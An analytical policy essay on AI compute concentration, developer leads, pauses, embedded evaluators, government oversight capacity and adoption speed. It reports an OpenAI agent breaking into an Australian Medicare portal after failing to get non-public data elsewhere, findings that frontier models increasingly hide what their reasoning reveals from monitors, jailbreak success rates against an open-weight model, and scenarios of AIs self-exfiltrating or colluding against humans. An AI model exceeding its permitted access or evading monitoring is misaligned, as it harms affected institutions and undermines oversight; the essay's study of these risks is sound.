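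Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

The largest owners of compute are not always the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore rents compute to Anthropic while also competing with it.

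For policy on developers, who uses compute is more informative than who owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
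| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Economists often summarise concentration by squaring each company's share, adding the squares, and dividing one by the sum. The result is the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated. For the medians above it is 4.5, so these five companies divided their compute fairly evenly. If one company had half the compute and the other four shared the rest equally, the result would be 3.2.

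Owning or renting more chips has not guaranteed a long lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. AI 2027 gives China a similar share, 12 per cent. Despite China's small share, a Chinese company has come within about three months of the best public models.

### What widens a lead and what closes it

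The clearest reason to expect a few developers to keep leading is that few companies could match OpenAI's planned spending on compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may be able to train directly on their users' feedback, which would give the leaders a benefit from customers beyond revenue. A developer that gives away its weights sees much less of how people use them.

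Automated research could make a lead of the same length more valuable. Buterin explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that produces a podcast on AI. If every developer's AI grows exponentially, the ratio between them stays the same, but it widens if growth accelerates. For instance, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with a three-month lead has 1.8 times (10<sup>0.25</sup>) as much as its rival. If it grows a hundredfold a year, the same lead gives it 3.2 times as much. In Buterin's worst case, one developer makes a sudden leap and finds the other possible improvements before anyone else can catch up.

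Followers can train a model on the outputs of a better one (distillation), read published methods, hire people who know the unpublished ones, or steal weights. They also benefit as training and running models gets cheaper. DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, and models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, according to Epoch AI.

Most of these help a company follow the leaders, not overtake them. Interconnects describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Distillation also needs the better model's outputs, which rivals would lose if a leader stopped selling its best model and used it only for research. Several companies could then look close in the usual rankings while one moved ahead in private.

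### When everyone else improves too

How dangerous a developer's lead is depends partly on what everyone else can do at the time. In the race ending of AI 2027, cancer and even ageing can be cured by 2029, a year before the biological attack. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* argues that people in such a world would have much better defences. Cleaner air could reduce the spread of a disease fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

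He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could use AI to find bugs in their code before release, and people could use their own AI to warn them about manipulation. These defences would not have to be perfect, because an AI might not try an attack that had a good chance of partly failing.

Buterin concludes that defence is unrealistic mainly when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread, and sees risks in both hostility to open-weight models and the urge to beat China. He still favours slowing down superintelligence, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

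Kokotajlo answered that the second-best AI that Buterin relies on would no longer be independent. He imagines that during 2028 the leading companies absorb, join or crush their competitors. He admitted that AI 2027, which he co-wrote, does not really say this about its "race" ending, so this part of the story rests on an unstated assumption.

He also thought a six-month lead would probably be too big for the defenders. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had a trustworthy AI, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson disagreed in the same discussion. He argued that a six-month delay seemed acceptable because building the physical infrastructure for either a takeover or a defence would take years.

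Other participants doubted that having many developers would help by itself. Several misaligned AIs might cooperate against humans, and even hundreds of companies might make the same mistake if they all trained similar models on similar data. Buterin's case for spreading AI therefore needs developers whose systems fail in different ways, and counting companies doesn't show whether they do.

### Open-weight models and the time to prepare

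In April 2026 Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai had similarly strong abilities. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past that model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

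Fasano and colleagues work for one of Z.ai's competitors, but other evidence supports their findings. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not do the same with Chrome. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks when the non-profit SaferAI tested it on hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

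A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's servers, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Approval before release is therefore the last reliable point of control over an open-weight model, and a foreign developer may not need that approval. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have stopped the Chinese developer Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

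A ban would also have drawbacks. For example, Mozilla describes how farmers in East Africa can diagnose cassava diseases with a small model that runs offline on a phone. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

Restriction may still be worthwhile if defenders use the months it provides, as Kapoor and Narayanan urge. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. The Firefox experiment also shows that repairing a flaw does not protect users until the repair reaches them.

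### Will every developer keep its promise?

Suppose rival developers promise to stop work if a model shows a specified danger, and each keeps its promise with probability 0.9, whatever the others do. The chance that all *n* of them comply is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 0.73 for three developers, 0.35 for ten and 0.04 for thirty. For ten developers to have a 0.9 chance of all complying, each would have to keep its promise with a probability of about 0.99.

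The calculation treats the developers' decisions as independent. A law would change that by giving all of them the same reason to comply. Suppose that the law works with probability 0.9, that each developer then complies with probability 0.99, and that nobody complies if the law fails.

| Developers | All comply with independent promises | All comply under the law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
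| 10 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

Each developer is about equally reliable in both cases, since 0.9 × 0.99 is about 0.89. The law does better because most of the risk is shared, so it does not build up as developers join. But when the law fails, all the developers break the rule together.

Shared suppliers can have a similar effect. A few companies make the chips and a few cloud providers own most of them, so a condition in these suppliers' contracts could bind many developers at once. It would work better on OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent chips, than on Google, which would have to enforce the condition on itself. Competition also makes developers' decisions depend on each other, but in a harmful way, because once one developer resumes work, the others have more reason to follow.

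A pause can fail if a single company refuses to join. With voluntary commitments to publish safety measures or report incidents, the public still learns something if nine companies out of ten comply. These commitments could still work as more companies reach the frontier, but a pause would increasingly have to be required by law.

### A six-month pause with a three-month lead

If the leaders pause for six months and a rival three months behind continues at its usual speed, the rival catches up halfway through the pause and is three months ahead by the end. In general, the leaders' lead after a pause is L − sP, where L is the original lead in months, P is the length of the pause in months, and s is the rival's speed as a share of its usual speed.

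| Original lead | Rival's speed | Lead after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Usual | −3 months |
| 3 months | Half | 0 |
| 7 months | Usual | 1 month |

A rival might well slow down during the pause, because it would have no newer models to distil and eventually nobody ahead to imitate. In the last row, the leaders have a three-month public lead and have used their models internally for another four months. They could then stay ahead through the pause, but outsiders would struggle to confirm this.

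Because the best open-weight developer is in China, a pause among American companies alone might give them about three months before someone else reached the public frontier. That could be enough to investigate one alarming result, but it is very little time to solve alignment. A longer pause would have to include the followers or slow them down.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

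Embedded evaluators can examine models before the public knows they exist, which benchmark rankings and tests just before release don't allow. They could tell outsiders whether a company's private lead is four weeks or four months. What METR learns at Anthropic, for example, is useful even if a rival refuses to take part.

Inviting outside evaluators into AI companies would be hard to sustain if many companies were developing frontier models. At six evaluators per company, three companies would need 18 people and thirty would need 180, all with rare skills and no conflict of interest. Companies can also choose not to invite evaluators. Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, but that is too late to prevent the release, and the tests don't show what the developer is still working on.

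### If one developer pulls far ahead

The assumption can fail in the other direction, leaving a single leader. Suppose automated research lets one company advance twice as fast as its nearest rival. If the company starts three months ahead, measured at the rival's pace, its lead grows by a month every month and reaches 15 months after a year.

METR's estimate that Anthropic had about doubled its pace makes this more plausible, but public models do not yet show such a gap. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Either the followers have also accelerated, or the leaders are keeping more of their progress private.

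A company with a 15-month lead could pause much more easily. It could stop for six months without anyone else's agreement and still be nine months ahead. But customers, governments and researchers would have no comparable system for checking its claims or defending themselves, and the company's leaders could gain enormous power even if their AI did exactly what they wanted.

Kokotajlo worries that the executives of one or two companies, together with the US President, could hold power without being accountable to anyone. He doubts that public pressure would prevent this. People disagree about what a responsible company should do, so a company can adopt a few popular measures and omit the ones that would limit its power, without giving outsiders clear evidence of bad faith.

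If one developer is far ahead, advice meant for a close race can do harm. A national project that merged the leading companies would remove the rivals most able to expose a failure. With no similar company to compare the leader with, embedded evaluators would matter more, and so would the company's right to redact their reports. Governments would have more reason to protect competitors' access to chips and to limit what officials may do with the leader's models. AI 2040 deliberately spreads the frontier for such reasons, but only after a treaty has slowed everyone down.

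If Anthropic or OpenAI pulled ahead while still renting most of its chips, its cloud providers could offer some protection by refusing to supply more. Google would be harder to restrain because it designs many of its own chips and owns the data centres that hold them.

### Measuring the private frontier

The most useful missing data are the dates when each company's internal models reach a given score. Embedded evaluators could confirm these dates and publish the delay between internal use and release without revealing how the models work. If the delay grew, the leaders could be extending their lead even if the gap between public models stayed at three months.

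Researchers could also watch what happens to followers when leaders withhold a model. Restricting Mythos Preview was a poor test because, according to Mantell and Stewart, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month with nearly the same hacking score, 162 against 165. The test would be clearer if all the leaders withheld a similar ability at once. If followers still matched that ability within a few months, distillation could not be the main reason they keep up, and restricting access to the best models would do little to slow them.

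Newer figures on compute use would show whether the fairly even division of December 2025 has lasted. They would need to include Chinese developers, which Epoch AI's comparison of five companies leaves out. Growth in both a company's share of compute and its private lead would be a stronger warning of concentrated power than a brief spell at the top of a public ranking.

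## Can governments do what the plans ask of them?

Supervising three companies is easier than supervising thirty, but a government must still be able to find out what they are doing and act on it. In June 2026 the US government took a leading company's best models off the market ten days after announcing a voluntary testing scheme. Yet by December Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and the federal office that tests models had a budget of $10 million a year. A scenario that assumes a capable state can therefore be right about some of the state's abilities and wrong about others.

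To carry out the plans, officials have to learn what is happening, decide what to do, enforce the decision, and keep it in force after the people who made it have left office. The main kinds of scenario require different things at each of these four steps.

| Step | Fast race | Treaty plans | Slow spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | Know what unreleased models can do | Find chips and secret research, at home and abroad | Collect reports of harm from many industries |
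| Decide | Choose within weeks | Reach a deal with a rival power | Pass laws and budgets over several years |
| Enforce | Restrain or take over a few companies | Inspect data centres and punish cheating | Get hospitals, schools and utilities to improve their defences |
| Keep in force | For months or a few years | For a decade or longer | For decades, with regular revision |

The slow-spread view needs no emergency powers, but it needs competent officials in far more places.

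### Learning what is happening

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

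| Event | Date | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials know | 19 September | 92 |

Australia's Prime Minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). His complaint was fair, since 83 of the 92 days passed before the government heard anything. If the law had given OpenAI three days to report the breach after documenting it, Services Australia would have known at least 26 days sooner. But a deadline that starts on discovery doesn't shorten the weeks before discovery. OpenAI found the breach only by looking back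 through billions of agent runs, so finding it sooner would have required better monitoring inside the company.

The government was responsible for the remaining nine days of delay. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and a weekend then added to the delay. This did little harm this time, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access. A nine-day delay would matter much more if an agent were still active.

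When developers cooperate, a government can learn roughly what the best AI models can do to a company's computers, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), AISI reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the result was a large change from April, when a model first beat AISI's small, weakly defended network.

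Governments do not know what AI models are doing at any given moment. AISI tests the models that companies give it, and no such test would have revealed that an agent was inside an Australian server. The tests may also become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that the best models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals.

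Britain's knowledge of AI models also depends partly on the US government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the US government's unpublished testing framework leaves it unclear whether American companies may still share their models with foreign governments. If they may not, a country with excellent evaluators could have few models for them to test.

The Australian case is a warning for a fast race, because the agent was internal and the government learned about it from the developer. It is less of a problem for the treaty plans, which rely on counting chips and on inspectors who do not depend on the developer to notify them. But a treaty that also bans research has to detect what people and AIs do inside a company, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect a break-in by its own agent.

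### Deciding what to do

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that Congress had in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. These two bills would leave the testing to independent organisations.

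The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, which would close the gap that lets OpenBrain conceal Agent-3 from the British government in AI 2027. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

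Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. To have them working by the end of 2027, Congress would have had to pass it by June 2026. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so if they are right, most of these rules will take effect after the event they are meant to govern. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but would have to use them before evaluators were in place to identify dangerous models. If automated research takes until the early 2030s, 18 months is an ordinary and perhaps sensible time to hire people and write standards.

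Passing a law may take longer than preparing for it. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The White House has moved much faster. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their models for up to 30 days of classified testing. On 12 June, before that testing could have begun, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) suggests that another company had warned officials about a loophole in the models' safeguards. The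 Commerce Department's restriction led Anthropic to withdraw the models from public use.

OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider release 12 days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The centre is a left-leaning think tank that has long opposed Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied in July that the government approves releases. It also describes officials choosing which organisations get early access.

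The US government has intervened more in 2026 than AI 2027 predicted. But its interventions concerned who could use a model, not how fast the developer could use that model to build the next one. They show that an American president can stop a product within days. They are weaker evidence that a president would notice or stop a company using each model to build the next one faster.

### Enforcing the decision

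Enforcement takes staff, money and legal powers, and no government has plenty of all three. The US centre that tests AI models, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure in 2026, so CAISSI's annual budget would pay for a little over two hours of that spending.

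The centre has other problems besides money. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre has stopped publishing its evaluations, and former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some hope this arrangement will bring the centre more influence and funding, while others fear officials will alter or suppress its findings. In June a House committee backed a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

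Other agencies share the work. Trump's June order assigned classified testing to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Brennan Center found that CISA had by then lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Commerce Department, which had only a consultative role in the testing, was the agency that acted against Anthropic.

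Britain's institute has roughly $80 million a year and strong technical staff, but it works mainly through agreements with developers. The EU's AI Office has more legal power. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These powers took effect in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but they also work on the rest of the Act and on promoting European AI.

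A government can try to enforce rules it has no legal authority to make. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the US administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to lawfully create mandatory licensing in its June order. Export controls gave the administration a legal tool for one purpose, but for most others it relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with it.

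In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. In October, the President's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges could still give the government a good deal of information, but they give it no way to make a company act on what the auditors find.

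### Keeping a rule in force

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, as NYU Stern notes in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which is longer than Biden's order lasted. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but a long delay gives opponents time to weaken it before anyone has seen it work.

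In Europe, too, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, in some cases by 16 months. Companies also change their promises. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026 so that any slowdown depends on rivals taking measures Anthropic can verify.

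Some reversals strengthen the rules. In June 2026 Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Six months later, none of the three main federal proposals would override a stronger state law. Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing, but within two weeks his officials were deciding who could use Anthropic's models. Axios, in *AI+ Government*, calls the result a "shadow AI policy" in which the government never spells out its rules. A scenario in which a government stays passive for several years is therefore about as doubtful as one in which it stays competent and determined.

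International agreements are still at an early stage. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

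CFG's treaty needs at least 20 countries or regions. The Paris Call has fewer than a third as many and lacks the two governments that matter most. It could still build habits that a treaty would need, such as sharing alerts quickly. AI 2040's deal would also have to last more than a decade, and AI 2040 itself gives the deal little better than an even chance of surviving ten years in good condition.

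### Working out what a government needs

Governments that doubt their own capacity could use capability-based planning to decide what to build. Mengesha and colleagues adapt this method from defence and emergency planning. They recommend that officials prepare abilities that help in many possible crises, because even the most probable crisis is unlikely to arrive as predicted. For example, an influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19.

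Their method begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. In each class they choose three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, they vary whether a few or many actors have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun improving itself. This keeps one kind of crisis from dominating the library, as happened when 12 of 15 American emergency-planning scenarios were about terrorism.

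They then define each capability as an action and its target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. For each capability in each scenario, raters ask:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a generally competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it change the outcome?
- How much harm would using it cause?

Officials can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A cautious government might look for capabilities that usually help and rarely do serious harm, while one worried about extinction might count only those that are essential in the worst scenarios.

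Coordination is widely useful, but it does not replace the power to stop something. In a pilot, the capabilities for coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every ranking rule, but did badly under the rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off deployed systems met it in 32 per cent.

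In the pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities rated. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them may in practice have nothing. If each of 12 capabilities had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of all 12 working would be 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 28 per cent. Real capabilities share staff and budgets, so they would tend to work or fail together, but steady progress on a long list may still give little protection until the list is nearly complete. Biological scenarios required far fewer capabilities, and existing institutions could improvise more of the response.

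These numbers are illustrative. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and supplied the judgements itself. The full list might contain substitutes that make some of the 12 less necessary, or more capabilities that are just as indispensable. The method also shows what a crisis would demand, not what any government has. Its ratings assume a generally competent state, and an agency that has lost a third of its staff might be less able to improvise.

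Governments should name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check their contacts with developers and foreign regulators beforehand. Both steps are inexpensive. Australia could have shortened its own nine-day delay this way, but not OpenAI's 83-day delay. The method also helps assess whether officials could carry out a policy, a question GO-Science's scenarios leave open. Every crisis in the library fits at least two of GO-Science's five futures, although most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

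### When AI changes the state itself

Most of the scenarios treat the state as something that acts on AI. The economist Samuel Hammond, in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), argues that AI will also change what states can do. AI makes it much easier to gather information, write documents and monitor other people, and many institutions depend on those things being difficult. A court that can handle a few thousand well-argued claims a year might receive a million. If citizens and companies adopt AI much faster than officials do, they could overwhelm the state.

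A state that adopts AI quickly could get better at each of the four steps. It could read every incident report, search company records for violations and inspect far more sites with the same staff. The same tools would let it read citizens' messages and find its critics. Hammond therefore sees a danger in a state too strong for society to restrain, as well as in one too weak to govern.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why a stronger state might also become less accountable. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, which gives people some power over them. If AI does most of that work, a government can ignore its citizens and still function. This could happen without superintelligence, a seizure of power or any AI disobeying an order. The process would probably be slow and uneven, and elections and courts could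 outlast the economic conditions that supported them.

AI 2040 in particular relies on governments staying accountable for years after the economic reason for their accountability has weakened. In that story, AIs and robots do 85 per cent of labour by 2035, but governments have to run a fair and careful slowdown until 2040. A shorter deal would reduce the risk that governments stop being accountable, but would leave less time for alignment research.

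In a 2026 dispute, a private developer and an independent court both acted as checks on the US government. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February the US Department of Defense designated the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal judge later concluded that this was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. A national project would remove one of these checks, because the developer could no longer refuse.

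### Three recommendations under three kinds of state

A weak state cannot reliably test models or enforce its rules, while an able state can do both and obeys the law itself. An abusive state uses its powers to benefit its rulers. A government can be both weak and abusive, for instance if it has too few experts to judge a model but enough power to punish the company that made it.

| Recommendation | Weak state | Able state | Abusive state |
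|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Reviews lapse or pile up | Officials stop dangerous products | Rulers favour allies and censor models |
| Treaty verification | Chips and secret research go unnoticed | Each side can check the other | Rulers hide a project of their own |
| National project | Spies steal the models | One authority imposes safeguards | Rulers control the strongest AI without a rival |

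How well **approval before release** works depends on what happens when officials miss the review deadline. Trump's June order gives the government up to 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier draft. The Brennan Center finds it unclear what happens if testers have not finished by then or disagree with the developer. If developers may release a model once the deadline passes, approval provides little protection in a weak state. If they must wait, an underfunded office can delay harmless products for months, which gives developers a reason to seek help from politicians.

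A capable government could make approval work for products from companies it can regulate. To affect a feedback loop, it would still need the SAFE draft's rule on internal deployment, and it could not stop a foreign developer from publishing an open-weight model.

A government that abuses its power could demand favors in exchange for approving a model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what models may say. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. It has not shown that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily check because the White House had not published the framework it completed in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models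 remains hidden*).

Published criteria, written reasons and a right to appeal in court would make abuse harder, but they would also slow approval, which is a problem if a dangerous model is weeks from release. A law could let officials halt a model immediately and require them to justify the decision to a judge soon afterwards. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to combine a temporary power of this kind with disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override.

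Verifying a treaty requires a capable government on each side, because a weak one may be unable to prove that it is complying. The discovery of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres suggests that even the US government, with years of experience in export controls, does not know where all such chips are. If a government cannot find the chips on its own territory, its treaty partners have to assume that it is either incompetent or cheating, and either conclusion might lead them to leave the treaty.

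If a government is abusive, treaties have an advantage over domestic approval because foreign inspectors do not answer to its rulers and have strong reason to expose a secret project. But treaties protect other countries better than they protect the government's own citizens. A register of every large cluster of chips, and a switch to turn each one off, would also help rulers control who may use AI at home.

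**A national project** requires the most from a government. Barnett and Scher think centralising development would make it easier to impose safeguards and reduce the number of people who could obtain dangerous models. But they say the project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its models from terrorists, avoid war, keep control of its AI and prevent an authoritarian power grab.

A weak state that nationalised the leading companies could lose their best staff and manage their models less competently. Private developers have security problems too, so a government with unusually strong defences against espionage might improve security. In an abusive state, nationalisation would be more dangerous if it succeeded than if it failed, because the rulers would control the most capable AI and would have removed the companies able to compete with it or refuse their orders. A government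 could pursue the more modest aim of an off switch, which would let it monitor and halt development without running it, though that power would also need limits.

### What would settle the question

Governments could learn a good deal within days by running a realistic exercise. Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented cloud servers, as Nova does in CFG's story. Officials would have to establish who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal power they could use to shut the servers down. If they found that nobody had that power, the government would know to legislate for it first.

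The next real incident will provide a comparison with Australia's 92 days. Companies could help by publishing the dates when each serious incident happened, when they noticed it, when they told the affected government and when that government responded. If companies kept taking a long time to notice incidents, governments would need better monitoring inside the companies. If the only persistent delay was in governments' responses, they would need a better-staffed office to receive the reports.

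In early 2027, outsiders will also be able to test whether voluntary promises can replace legal powers. They can check whether all six companies have hired auditors, what the auditors may examine and whether anyone publishes the findings. The hardest evidence to get will be a case in which an auditor objects to a profitable model. The case for relying on promises will be stronger if the company then delays the model without a government order. If it releases the model anyway and officials cannot stop it, approval before release will need a statute.

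Evidence about abuse has to come from how officials treat different companies. If the White House published its framework and its reasons for each restriction, researchers could compare models with similar test results and see whether companies critical of the government waited longer than companies friendly to it. A larger budget for CAISSI would improve the tests, but researchers still could not check for this bias while the criteria remained secret.

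## How fast is AI put to use?

A developer's own staff use a new model first. Customers get it later, if at all, and most organisations take longer still to change how they work. These gaps are now wide. By May 2026 Claude was writing 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's products and systems, but the Census Bureau found that only 18 per cent of American firms used AI in late 2025. A scenario can be right about how fast one stage happens and wrong about the others, and the speed of each stage matters to different policies.

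### Internal use, release and diffusion

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class with limits on hacking and dangerous biology (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic's scientists used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to design proteins about ten times as fast, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

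| Speed | What it measures | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How soon a developer puts a model to work on its own projects | Scarce chips, security rules, the developer's own caution |
| Release | How soon customers get the model, and which customers | Failed safety tests, government orders, commercial strategy |
| Diffusion | How soon organisations change what they do | Integration, training, regulation, lack of trust |

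Scenario writers often fix one of these speeds and then draw conclusions about all three. GO-Science, for example, gives each of its futures a single adoption score. Its Slow Burn scenario gets the lowest possible score even though AI writes nearly all code, so a developer could automate much of its own research without raising the score. GO-Science also links high capability to fast adoption, but that link concerns diffusion, not what a developer does with a model before release. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption doesn't establish how fast developers use AI internally either.

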